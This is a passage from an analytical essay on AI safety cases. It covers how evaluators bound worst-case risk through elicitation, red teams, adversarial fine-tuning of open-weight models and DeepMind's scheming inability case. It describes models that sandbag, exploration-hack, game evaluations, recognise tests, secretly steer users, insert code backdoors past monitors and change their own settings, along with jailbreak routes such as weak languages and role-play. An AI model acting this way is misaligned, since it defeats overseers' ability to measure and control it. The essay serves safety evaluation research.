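Evaluators with access to the weights can also run experiments that change the model, and the limits on testing a fixed model don't apply to these experiments. Mahran discusses work by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when a model was instructed to underperform, some amount of noise improved its scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. Fine-tuning on a few good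 demonstrations, a standard part of elicitation, can also recover abilities that a model has been trained to hide.

An evaluator who has the weights can apply a planned training update to a copy and test the result. In a shorter summary of their work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the rule for updating them or the behaviour after the update. Examining the weights helps in the toy network, for example, because an evaluator can tell 10 and 0.1 from 1 and 1.

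### Evidence from training and from use

The researchers trained the fragile models in the experiments to be fragile. A developer can use records of its training data and methods to show that it did not do this, and an outside evaluator can check them. If the records are complete and nobody tampered with the data, they are good evidence against deliberately built triggers, but they are weaker evidence against triggers that arise by accident. Srivastava recommends safeguards during training but lists as an open question whether any training method can provably prevent a model from acquiring a hidden trigger.

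Srivastava also recommends monitoring in use, again without a supporting theorem. Monitoring could help if the trigger is more common in real requests than in tests. In the earlier example, the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000, so a batch of 1,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of including it. If a fifth of real requests contain the trigger, 20 real requests have a 99% chance of including it. A developer could therefore learn more about this danger from the first few minutes of a small trial release than from the whole test programme, as long as somebody checks the answers and can recognise a harmful one.

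Reviewing real use has less advantage over testing when the trigger is rare in use as well, and it allows real harm to occur before the review detects it. A provider that reviews a random 1% of requests will, on average, answer about 99 harmful ones before it reviews one. That may be acceptable if the harm is a rude reply to a customer, but not if it is working help with a biological weapon.

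## Crediting the most dangerous configuration

Monitoring a model in use finds a fault only after it has reached somebody. If a single success could be a disaster, the developer has to make the argument for safety before release, and so has to decide what to assume about configurations nobody has tested. Worst-case credit assumes the most dangerous one. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Someone who wants to do harm can choose the configuration in which the model runs.
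2. The harm would be severe and hard to reverse.
3. Evaluators cannot rule out that a dangerous configuration is among the choices.

The conclusion is that the safety case must hold in the most dangerous configuration this person could reach. Authors rarely write out all these steps, but OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model and parts of Anthropic's safety policy can be read as relying on them.

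Averages are misleading because attackers can choose their configuration, and they know which one they are using even if the evaluator does not. In the invented example of four configurations, 0.23% of harmful requests succeed overall, but an attacker who can get the safeguards switched off succeeds 20% of the time. If attempts are independent, that attacker has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten requests, compared with 1% in the standard setting.

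The first premise fails for anything users can't choose, such as which version of a model answers when the provider switches between versions at random and outsiders can't tell them apart.

The second premise explains why the developer can't rely on fixing the problem later. Although a company can correct a rude chatbot after release, it can't recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, once people have copies.

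The third premise is easy to abuse because evaluators can strictly rule out very little. Anyone could fail any model by imagining a dangerous system prompt, without knowing whether one exists. Anyone making the argument needs some reason to think that the configuration is reachable and dangerous, and evaluators look for it through elicitation.

### A red team in place of attackers

An evaluator can't run every reachable configuration, but may be able to run one that is at least as dangerous as any an attacker would find. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes elicitation as this kind of substitution, and defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors that a coding model inserts into its developer's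 software. To bound that number, researchers build programming tasks in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A red team prompts the model to attack as well as it can, and the researchers then estimate conservatively what would happen in real use.

In human-bounding elicitation, the red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The developer treats the red team's best result as an upper limit on what those people could achieve, so the red team must be at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for and are probably each more skilled.

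The comparison looks worse for the red team once attackers can use other people's discoveries. Suppose each contractor has a 0.5% chance of finding a certain jailbreak, which gives the team a 39% chance. If 10,000 hobbyists each have a 0.05% chance, at least one will almost certainly find it, and a terrorist then only has to read about it. Redwood Research answers that the red team can read the same publications. That helps with tests the team runs after publication, but not with a safety case that relies on earlier tests.

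The post therefore restricts its analysis to stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A developer that keeps its model on secure servers can treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods, rerun the tests as methods improve, and restrict access if the results become alarming. After an open-weight release, the developer could still rerun the tests but could do little about alarming results. Redwood Research also doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

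### A tuned model in place of an untrusted one

A model might also perform worse in tests than in deployment, no matter who prompts it. Generalization-bounding elicitation deals with this by testing a version of the model that should perform at least as well as the original ever would in deployment. The post discusses two ways to produce such a version.

The easier way is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer first lists the reasons a model might underperform, including sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a tendency to imitate people. For example, a model asked to fool a detector might write what a person would say instead of working out what would succeed.

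The developer then claims that helpful-only training removes most of these habits. This is plausible for habits that appear across many tasks, because training will expose and correct them, but less so for a model that sandbags only on the few tests that matter most. The developer therefore needs a separate claim that such narrow sandbagging is unlikely.

The post suggests three kinds of evidence for this claim. The first is that the model is unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy. The second is that its scores follow the trend of earlier models. The third is that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do, whereas a sandbagging model might fail on unexpected problems.

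When the post appeared, its author thought models were barely able to reason their way to sandbagging. The evidence for this view has since weakened. The AI Security Institute found that every model it tested could reliably tell its evaluation scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to. A model has to recognise the important tests in order to fail only those, though recognising a test is not the same as failing it on purpose.

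Hubinger (2023) argues more generally, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, that evaluators can trust behavioural tests that don't use fine-tuning only if they have an independent reason to believe the model isn't gaming them. Anthropic expressed such a belief in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview when it said it did not think the model's deception capabilities were strong enough to invalidate its evidence. The argument would be circular if that belief were based on the same tests.

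The more demanding way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, or on tasks like it. This needs three claims:

- if the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks;
- underperformance costs the model something during training, through higher error or lower reward;
- wherever underperformance has this cost, training removes it.

The first claim can fail when there are too few tasks. In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags only on the task that involves collusion, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. If it is, the model is never trained on it, and the developer concludes that the model can't collude.

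The second claim fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants, so training such an agent to copy a person might make it worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding results, but it can only reinforce strategies that the model tries. A model could deliberately avoid promising strategies, a behaviour called exploration hacking. According to the post, this is fairly easy to counter in simple cases, because a person can tell the model which strategy to try.

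The third claim can fail for mundane reasons. Demonstrations are expensive, so the developer may not have enough of them. If the model sandbags on only a few of many training tasks, correcting the sandbagging barely reduces the total error, so training may not remove it. The post expresses more concern about such failures than about gradient hacking, in which a model would strategically interfere with its own training.

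A developer can check its elicitation method with a stress test. Researchers build a model that hides a known ability, for example by performing well only when the prompt contains a password, and see whether elicitation recovers the ability without the password. Success with several models built in different ways is a reason to trust the method. However, these models underperform by design, and a model that underperforms for other reasons might respond differently. Researchers also cannot use a stress test to check for an ability that they have no way of bringing out.

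### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a capable attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that they did this because developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the released version, which an attacker can change.

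The researchers trained the model further to stop it refusing requests and to improve its skills in biology and in cybersecurity. They brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

On one of the biology tests, a set of questions that need long written answers, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts. Applying the released model's score to modified copies would have given them best-case credit and badly underestimated their ability. However, the model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

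The researchers compared the modified model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four further tests, run by OpenAI with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about level on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did worse than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either field.

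This is an inability argument that gives worst-case credit to modified copies. Its weak point is that the comparison places gpt-oss at or below the level of a model that was itself below High, but doesn't show how far below the threshold gpt-oss is. OpenAI had recently begun treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the gap may not have been large.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These comparisons support a different claim, that the release would add little to what attackers already had. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but often by small margins. On the SecureBio tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

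The team compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival models it had not fine-tuned, though an attacker could have improved those too. This probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. But a small addition can still be dangerous. If developers may release any model that is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can take open-weight models past any fixed limit.

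"Worst-case" in the study's title also refers to a limited set of modifications. The model card describes testing "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. That range excludes attackers with much larger budgets and training methods invented after August 2025. Wallace and colleagues give some evidence that the obvious next steps would not have helped. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't improve the biology results, and scaffolding and training on demonstrations were minimally effective in cybersecurity.

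OpenAI's staff also used the company's most effective internal training methods, which few attackers could have matched, so the human-bounding claim was fairly strong in 2025. It weakens every year because people who downloaded the weights can apply newer methods to them.

### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

An inability argument can also concern what a model might do without a human attacker, such as scheming, which means deliberately and covertly pursuing a goal that its developers and users don't endorse. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a safety case that a model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming even if it were misaligned. They tested the company's Gemini 2.5 models and several from other companies.

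They argue that a model needs both stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and the model would need it at the level of the top 5% of people. Basic situational awareness means that the model understands its own circumstances well enough to use them.

Five challenges test stealth. In one, an email assistant has to make its user miss a meeting and hide the evidence. Another eleven test situational awareness. In one of those, an agent has to notice that its own settings limit the length of its output, then change them. The safety case holds as long as a model passes fewer than four of the stealth challenges or fewer than nine of the situational awareness challenges. The models passed two stealth challenges and three situational awareness challenges.

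The case is fairly robust to small changes in configuration, because it holds if the model lacks either ability. To overturn it, a new scaffold or better prompts would have to add at least two passes in stealth and six in situational awareness. But a single improvement could raise both scores. Long-term memory, for instance, might help an agent both notice patterns in how people monitor it and understand its own settings.

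The researchers explicitly told the models to act covertly or break rules, so the challenges measure ability rather than inclination. They searched for effective prompts only with the Gemini models, then reused the best ones on the other models, and say they are less confident in the results for those models. Cao and colleagues found that different models did worst on different wordings, which suggests that this caution is right.

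Response time also affected the results, though few evaluators would think of it as part of a dangerous configuration. In one challenge, the model advises a person on a hiring decision while secretly steering them towards the weaker candidate. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without arousing suspicion more often than human saboteurs did, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers delayed its replies, its success rate fell by 8 percentage points.

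For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. Their most relevant criticism here was that DeepMind did not define the system. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A result for the bare model would support a much narrower claim than a result for every system that DeepMind's staff might build around it.

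The reviewers also didn't know whether "internal deployment", which the case covers, meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls products such as Android and Chrome. DeepMind applies the case to a model's "immediate successors" too, which nobody had tested when the case was written. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities in question, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful. They want the case to state which observations would invalidate it.

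They also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both incidents required only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary checks.

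CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss fell below the $1 billion at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a model which repeatedly tried to cause harm would have to avoid being caught. But a single accepted change may be enough to cause severe harm, as it was for CrowdStrike. If so, a model with permission to alter important software could do such harm without exceptional stealth, whereas the same model in a chat window could not. The stealth a model needs therefore depends on its configuration, but the safety case sets one level for all configurations.

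The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* lists a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, so the same problems of definition now affect its policy.

### What policies and protocols ask of elicitation

The worst case a test finds depends on how hard the testers tried. The AI Security Institute has a checklist of what it expects its researchers to do. They choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep the data used to develop prompts out of the final test. They look for gross failures and fix them, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They report both successful and failed experiments, so that colleagues don't repeat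 the failed ones.

Anthropic might have caught some mistakes with such a list. The version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes an October 2024 review in which the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

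Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now leaves the choice of elicitation techniques to the company's experts. Its main text commits Anthropic to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to share its findings in its Risk Reports. External reviewers of those reports must know how evaluations can mislead. Leaving the choice to experts is more flexible than a checklist, which would soon go out of date, but readers have to judge the quality of the elicitation afterwards from what the company reports.

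The policy is more specific about whom a safety argument must cover. For each capability threshold, it recommends what any frontier developer should be able to argue.

| What the AI system could help to do | People the argument should cover | Routes it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Use of the product; stolen weights |
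| Develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams | Use of the product; stolen or modified weights |
| Automate research in fields such as AI or weapons development | Any team, including those backed by leading states, and malicious insiders | The same routes, and internal tools with fewer restrictions |

This can be read as worst-case credit over a set of configurations that grows with the stakes. A developer may leave out a hostile state that steals the weights and retrains the model when assessing the least capable systems in the table, but must include both such a state and its own employees for the most capable. These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Its own plans are less demanding in places.

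For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework tests to both the ordinary model and adversarially fine-tuned versions. This is more demanding than anything in the main text of Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI was publishing the weights, so anyone could fine-tune the model.

Neither company's approach guarantees that readers can check the result. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* calls for better elicitation but acknowledges that this takes substantial resources. It also asks companies to explain what evidence would change their minds, which it considers easy. Redwood Research accepts that companies will simplify these arguments for now, provided that outsiders can see the simplifications and the reasons for them.

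### Where the set of configurations ends

Critics of worst-case credit can object that no model would ever pass, because someone can always imagine a configuration with a cleverer prompt, another tool or a larger fine-tuning budget.

Engineers in other fields also have to decide how bad a worst case to plan for, since it is always possible to imagine a bigger earthquake. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how the nuclear industry sets a limit by specifying a "design basis", the set of worst-case challenges from the environment that a plant has to withstand. This gives engineers a finite list of challenges to design for, and critics can dispute what is on it.

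The equivalent for a model is a list of reachable configurations. For each part of the configuration, the developer records who could change it, how much money or effort that would take, and what would prevent them. A customer of an ordinary chat service can change the system prompt for free. Changing the weights would require using a fine-tuning service or stealing the weights. If the developer offers no such service and has good evidence that its security would stop the thieves it is worried about, it can leave modified weights off the list.

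The list may be the weakest part of the argument. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its specification. They trace the failures that did occur to the earlier step of checking that the safety requirements covered every hazard. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. By analogy, a safety case with a design basis may be more likely to fail because its list omits a configuration than because a listed one was tested badly.

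The analogy is also imperfect because a model's list is harder to write. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where people will use it, so application developers have to do much of the hazard analysis. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, can look for gaps in the design basis, and they can learn from a published list which routes the developer considered.

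A developer can make the boundary firmer by enforcing it. Engineers often define a region in which they have shown a system to be safe, then add a separate guard that keeps the system inside it. In a nuclear plant, the region might be defined by limits on pressure and temperature. A model provider could similarly block any tool it hasn't approved, which would limit the list of configurations to those the block allows.

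### How large a safety margin should be

Even with a finite list, testing finds only a lower bound on the true maximum, apart from sampling error. Write $\hat m$ for the highest rate of dangerous success that evaluators found, $M$ for the true maximum over the reachable configurations and $\ell$ for the limit. The safety case needs $M \le \ell$, but the evaluators know only $\hat m$. The usual reply is to add a safety margin $g$ and require

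$$\hat m + g \le \ell.$$

The margin $g$ is large enough if $g \ge M - \hat m$, so the developer needs evidence about how much the tests missed. Without that evidence, the margin makes the limit stricter, but nobody can tell whether it is strict enough.

The search itself gives some evidence of how large a margin is needed. In the data from Cao and colleagues for Llama-2-70B-chat, an evaluator who stopped after five wordings would have needed a margin of at least 7 points just to cover six more wordings of the same kind. Those data don't show what a different kind of search, such as one that included fine-tuning, would have found.

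Stress tests, in which researchers hide a model's ability and then try to elicit it, give evidence of how large the margin should be. Suppose elicitation always recovered at least 80% of the hidden ability. If the real model behaves the same way and scores 4% after elicitation, its true rate is at most $4\%/0.8$, or 5%, and the margin should be 1 point. If elicitation sometimes recovered only 20%, the true rate could be as high as 20%, and the margin should be 16 points. The margin depends heavily on whether the models in the stress tests resemble the real one, which is hard to establish.

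Developers have found margins difficult to justify. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", an allowance for further growth in a model's scale. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It added that its techniques couldn't confidently predict any buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale.

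Better elicitation can also use up such a buffer without any growth in scale. The AI Security Institute cites gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. If a developer had tested a model with little elicitation, gains of that size could have used up most of a sixfold buffer or exceeded it several times over.

DeepMind's scheming case has margins of a different kind. A model passes a stealth challenge if it does better than the top half of the human participants, although the argument is about the top 5% of people. This lower threshold is cautious because it makes the challenges easier to pass. The researchers chose it because they had few participants, as few as five in some challenges, and Phuong and colleagues call the exact thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The margins probably help, but nobody has measured how much protection they give.

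### Whether any model could pass

The premises of the argument for worst-case credit limit it to severe harms and to settings that someone can select. It doesn't require developers to assume the worst about every setting and then add a margin, which might prevent them from ever releasing anything useful. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for example, covered biology and cybersecurity, not every way the model might give a bad answer. Where the harm is mild or nobody controls the setting, the developer can use another rule.

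The gpt-oss release is also a counterexample to the strongest version of this objection, that a demanding worst-case test will always block a release. OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, concluded that the result was below its threshold, and published the weights.

However, the model passed because its abilities were limited. As models improve, more of them will have dangerous abilities in some reachable configuration, and an inability argument will fail for those models however carefully the developer defines the set. A company that keeps the weights can instead argue from its safeguards, and consider only the worst configuration attackers can reach while those safeguards are running. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so worst-case credit would rule out releasing any sufficiently capable one. That would be a real loss to researchers and businesses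 that depend on such models. Supporters of the rule have to accept that loss or argue that the danger is small compared with what is already available.

Competition makes the drawbacks of assuming the worst case harder to accept. Anthropic previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, it must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Under such a policy, a bad worst-case result counts against a release but doesn't automatically prevent it.

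## Averaging over possible configurations

A company that has to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks needs to know how likely the risks are, and worst-case credit leaves that out. Averaged credit takes it into account, but its supporters need four premises:

1. A decision about release should depend on expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.
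2. The developer knows the probabilities of the configurations well enough.
3. Approving the model does not change those probabilities.
4. Safety in one configuration can make up for harm in another.

Few safety documents spell this argument out, but anyone who sets a limit on the overall probability of a catastrophe, as Clymer and colleagues do, seems to rely on it.

The premise about expected harm is less restrictive than it looks. Someone who thinks one accident killing a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents killing one person each can count the large accident as more harmful and still take the average. Whether the other premises hold depends much more on the deployment.

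### Ordinary users who phrase requests differently

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to answer customers' questions about doses of common medicines. The figures are invented.

| How customers ask | Share of questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 70% | 0.1% |
| A few keywords | 25% | 0.5% |
| Misspelt or in mixed languages | 5% | 2% |

The average is 0.295%, or 2,950 wrong answers per million questions. The chain can estimate it without the table by drawing 10,000 questions at random from its traffic and having pharmacists check the answers. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. The sample also includes ways of asking that nobody thought to list, in proportion to how often customers use them.

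A regulator's approval of the product doesn't change the shares, because it doesn't affect how customers spell. The shares may drift if the chain opens branches in another country, but a new sample would show that.

The weakest premise is that safety for some customers can make up for harm to others. If the misspelt questions come mostly from people who are still learning the language, they face 20 times the error rate of customers who write full sentences, and other customers' safety does not protect them. The chain could address this by setting a separate limit for each group.

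A worst-case figure would be less useful to the pharmacy. The earlier experiments with paraphrases showed that the highest error rate keeps rising as testers try more wordings. Customers also aren't searching for the wording that produces a wrong dose.

### An attacker who looks for the weak setting

Suppose a model usually refuses to help people make poisons, but does so less reliably in one little-used language. Harmful requests succeed 40% of the time in that language and 0.2% of the time in any other. Currently, 0.5% of harmful requests are in that language, so the average success rate is about 0.4%, well within a limit of 1%.

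Then somebody describes the weakness on a forum. The average passes 1% once 2% of harmful requests use the language, and reaches about 20% if half of them do. If all of them do, it is 40%, the same as worst-case credit. The developer's original figure was accurate when it was measured, but it depended on attackers not knowing about the weakness. For the same reason, the savings that Wu and colleagues found from sampling requests in proportion to use last only while those proportions stay the same.

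Repairs also look better than they are because attackers can switch methods. Suppose half of all harmful requests use the weak language and the developer fixes the weakness, so that requests in every language succeed 0.2% of the time. If the shares of requests stay fixed, the average success rate falls from about 20% to 0.2%. But if the attackers who used that language find a role-play prompt that works 25% of the time, the average falls only to 12.6%.

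A supporter of averaging can answer that the developer should forecast the attackers' response and average over the forecast. If there is a 30% chance that the weakness becomes public and half of harmful requests then exploit it, the expected success rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.4\% + 0.3 \times 20.1\% \approx 6.3\%.$$

This is a sound reply, and the model now fails. However, the developer now relies on a forecast it can't easily check instead of a share it could measure. Its logs are a poor guide, because monitoring is most likely to miss attackers who disguise their requests well.

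Refusing other people does not make up for the harm here either. If one success is enough to make a poison, the thousands of failed requests do not help the victims. The harm depends on the number of successes, so the developer has to multiply the success rate by the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.4%, a thousand harmful requests produce about four successes.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

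The weights so far have been shares of use, which are frequencies. An evaluator who doesn't know which configuration is running has to use degrees of belief instead. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about what will happen in the world, such as which of tomorrow's customers will misspell a word. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge. For instance, a provider either has or hasn't switched off a classifier, and the evaluator's 1% reflects not knowing which.

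The arithmetic of averaging is the same for a frequency and a doubt, but they call for different responses. To reduce a frequency, the developer has to change the system or the way people use it, whereas an evaluator can reduce a doubt just by finding out more. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) point out in *Confidence* that engineers often do analysis and verification that raise their confidence in a system without changing it. If an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the classifier is off, an inspection may show within a day whether it is, so it would make little sense to accept or reject the product on the average before asking for one.

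Degrees of belief are also harder to check. The pharmacy can compare its average with next month's answers, but a single release can't show whether 1% was the right level of doubt. A regulator who approves 100 models, with a justified doubt of 1% about each, should expect about one bad approval. But if every doubt comes from the same gap in testing, the bad approvals will tend to occur together. The regulator may see none for years and then discover that dozens of models have the same fault.

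For these reasons, a safety case should, where possible, separate how safe the system is from how confident people can be in that assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to give a judgement on each. "A failure rate below 0.1%, with 99% confidence" gives a decision-maker more information than a single average.

### How doubt enters a number

A larger safety case sometimes needs a single number as an input. The British nuclear industry needed one in the early 1990s for the software that was to protect the Sizewell B reactor. The software was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the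 software on that basis. It was never clear how confident anyone was in either figure. Even if an assessor was 99% sure of one in 1,000, the plant's engineers would still have had to decide how to account for the other 1%.

Bloomfield and colleagues answer this with a worst-case calculation. Suppose an assessor will say only that they are $1-x$ confident that the probability of failure is below $y$. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. The least favourable one puts all of the confident part at $y$, the highest value it allows, and all of the doubt at certain failure. The probability of failure on a random demand is then at most

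$$(1-x)\,y + x \times 1 = x + y - xy.$$

With $x = 1\%$ and $y = 0.1\%$, the bound is about 1.1%, almost all of it from the doubt, $x$. If the assessor claimed 0.01% instead, with the same confidence, the bound would fall only to 1.01%. Halving the doubt while keeping the original 0.1% claim would lower it to 0.6%.

This is the formula for the upper end of the interval for unseen use, with the assessor's doubt replacing the unseen share. So the product narrowly fails a 1% limit, even though the assessor is 99% sure that its risk is a tenth of that.

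Stricter limits quickly become impractical. An assessor who supports a limit of one failure in 1,000 by claiming one in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. For a limit of one in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

As with that interval, assuming a limit on how bad the true figure could be lowers the bound. If the true figure can't be more than 100 times the claimed 0.1%, the bound drops from 1.1% to about 0.2%. Bloomfield and colleagues regard such assumptions as possible but harder to defend.

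Even without the least favourable distribution, the average over an assessor's actual beliefs is often higher than the assessor's best guess. A failure probability estimated at 0.3% can't be lower than zero but could be many times higher, and the high possibilities pull the average up. Bloomfield and colleagues plot a distribution whose most likely value is 0.3% and whose average is 1%. They also asked 12 experts to assess a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100, yet the average of their beliefs was about one in 100.

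### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a distribution of belief, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. Assessors rarely have a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the beliefs they can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Before any tests, that answer is $x + y - xy$.

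Passing tests changes which prior is least favourable. A system that was certain to fail would have failed the first test, so a single pass rules that possibility out. To do the most damage after $n$ passes, the doubt has to sit at a failure probability $p$ that is low enough for the system to have survived the tests but still well above $y$. The highest probability of failure on the next request is

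$$\max_{p \ge y}\; \frac{(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)^n + x\,p\,(1-p)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x\,(1-p)^n}.$$

For $x = 1\%$ and $y = 0.1\%$, this gives:

| Tests passed, with no failures | Least favourable place for the doubt | Bound on the next request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.10% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.104% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1004% |

Ten passes remove most of what the doubt adds to the bound. More passes cannot take the bound below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed anything stronger. Bishop and colleagues warn that the conservative approach can be very unforgiving until the assessor has extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

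The calculation holds only if the tests represent real use and the testers recognise every failure. Bishop and colleagues attach the same conditions to a simpler result, that 4,602 tests without a failure justify 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000. Hidden configurations violate the first condition. Suppose the assessor's 1% doubt is that users receive a different configuration from the one tested. The tested configuration passes whether or not the doubt is correct, so the passes do not reduce the doubt, and the bound stays at 1.1% however many tests are run.

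### Rules between the average and the worst case

An evaluator who cannot settle on one probability may still know enough to rule some out. Suppose that harmful requests succeed 0.2% of the time with a provider's safeguards on and 30% of the time with them off. If the evaluator thinks the chance that they are off is between 1% and 5%, the expected success rate is between 0.5% and 1.7%.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard justification for a rule that covers such cases. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every prior in a set and judges the option by the worst result. Here the evaluator would use 1.7%, so the product would fail a limit of 1%. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's main assumptions is that someone indifferent between two gambles will like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since mixing them hedges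 against not knowing the odds.

Their rule gives averaged credit if the set contains a single prior, and worst-case credit, which is 30% in this example, if it contains every possible prior. The bound $x + y - xy$ comes from applying the same rule to all the priors that fit the assessor's one statement. The rule can also cover attackers who respond to the system. In the example of the little-used language, the developer could let the share of harmful requests in that language range from the present 0.5% to 50%, and would then have to report about 20%.

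Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, had proposed a simpler compromise in 1951. The decision-maker puts a weight $\alpha$ on the worst outcome and $1-\alpha$ on the best:

$$R_{\text{Hurwicz}} = \alpha\,R_{\text{worst}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{best}}.$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$, the product above scores about 3.2%. The rule ignores everything between the extremes. Two products whose risks both range from 0.2% to 30% get the same score, even if one has a risk of 0.2% in nearly all of its configurations and the other has a risk of 25% in nearly all of its own. The weight is also a choice about how pessimistic to be, so no inspection or test could show that 10% was wrong.

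A set of priors suits a safety case better because people can use evidence to argue about its bounds. The product in the example meets the 1% limit if the chance that the safeguards are off is below about 2.7%. The evaluator therefore only has to find out whether the provider's records and controls are good enough to rule out a higher chance, without settling on an exact probability.

### Putting numbers on confidence in an AI safety case

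In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident one could be in a safety case for cyberattacks that builds on the template by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors check an argument's logic and look for objections before attaching probabilities to its parts.

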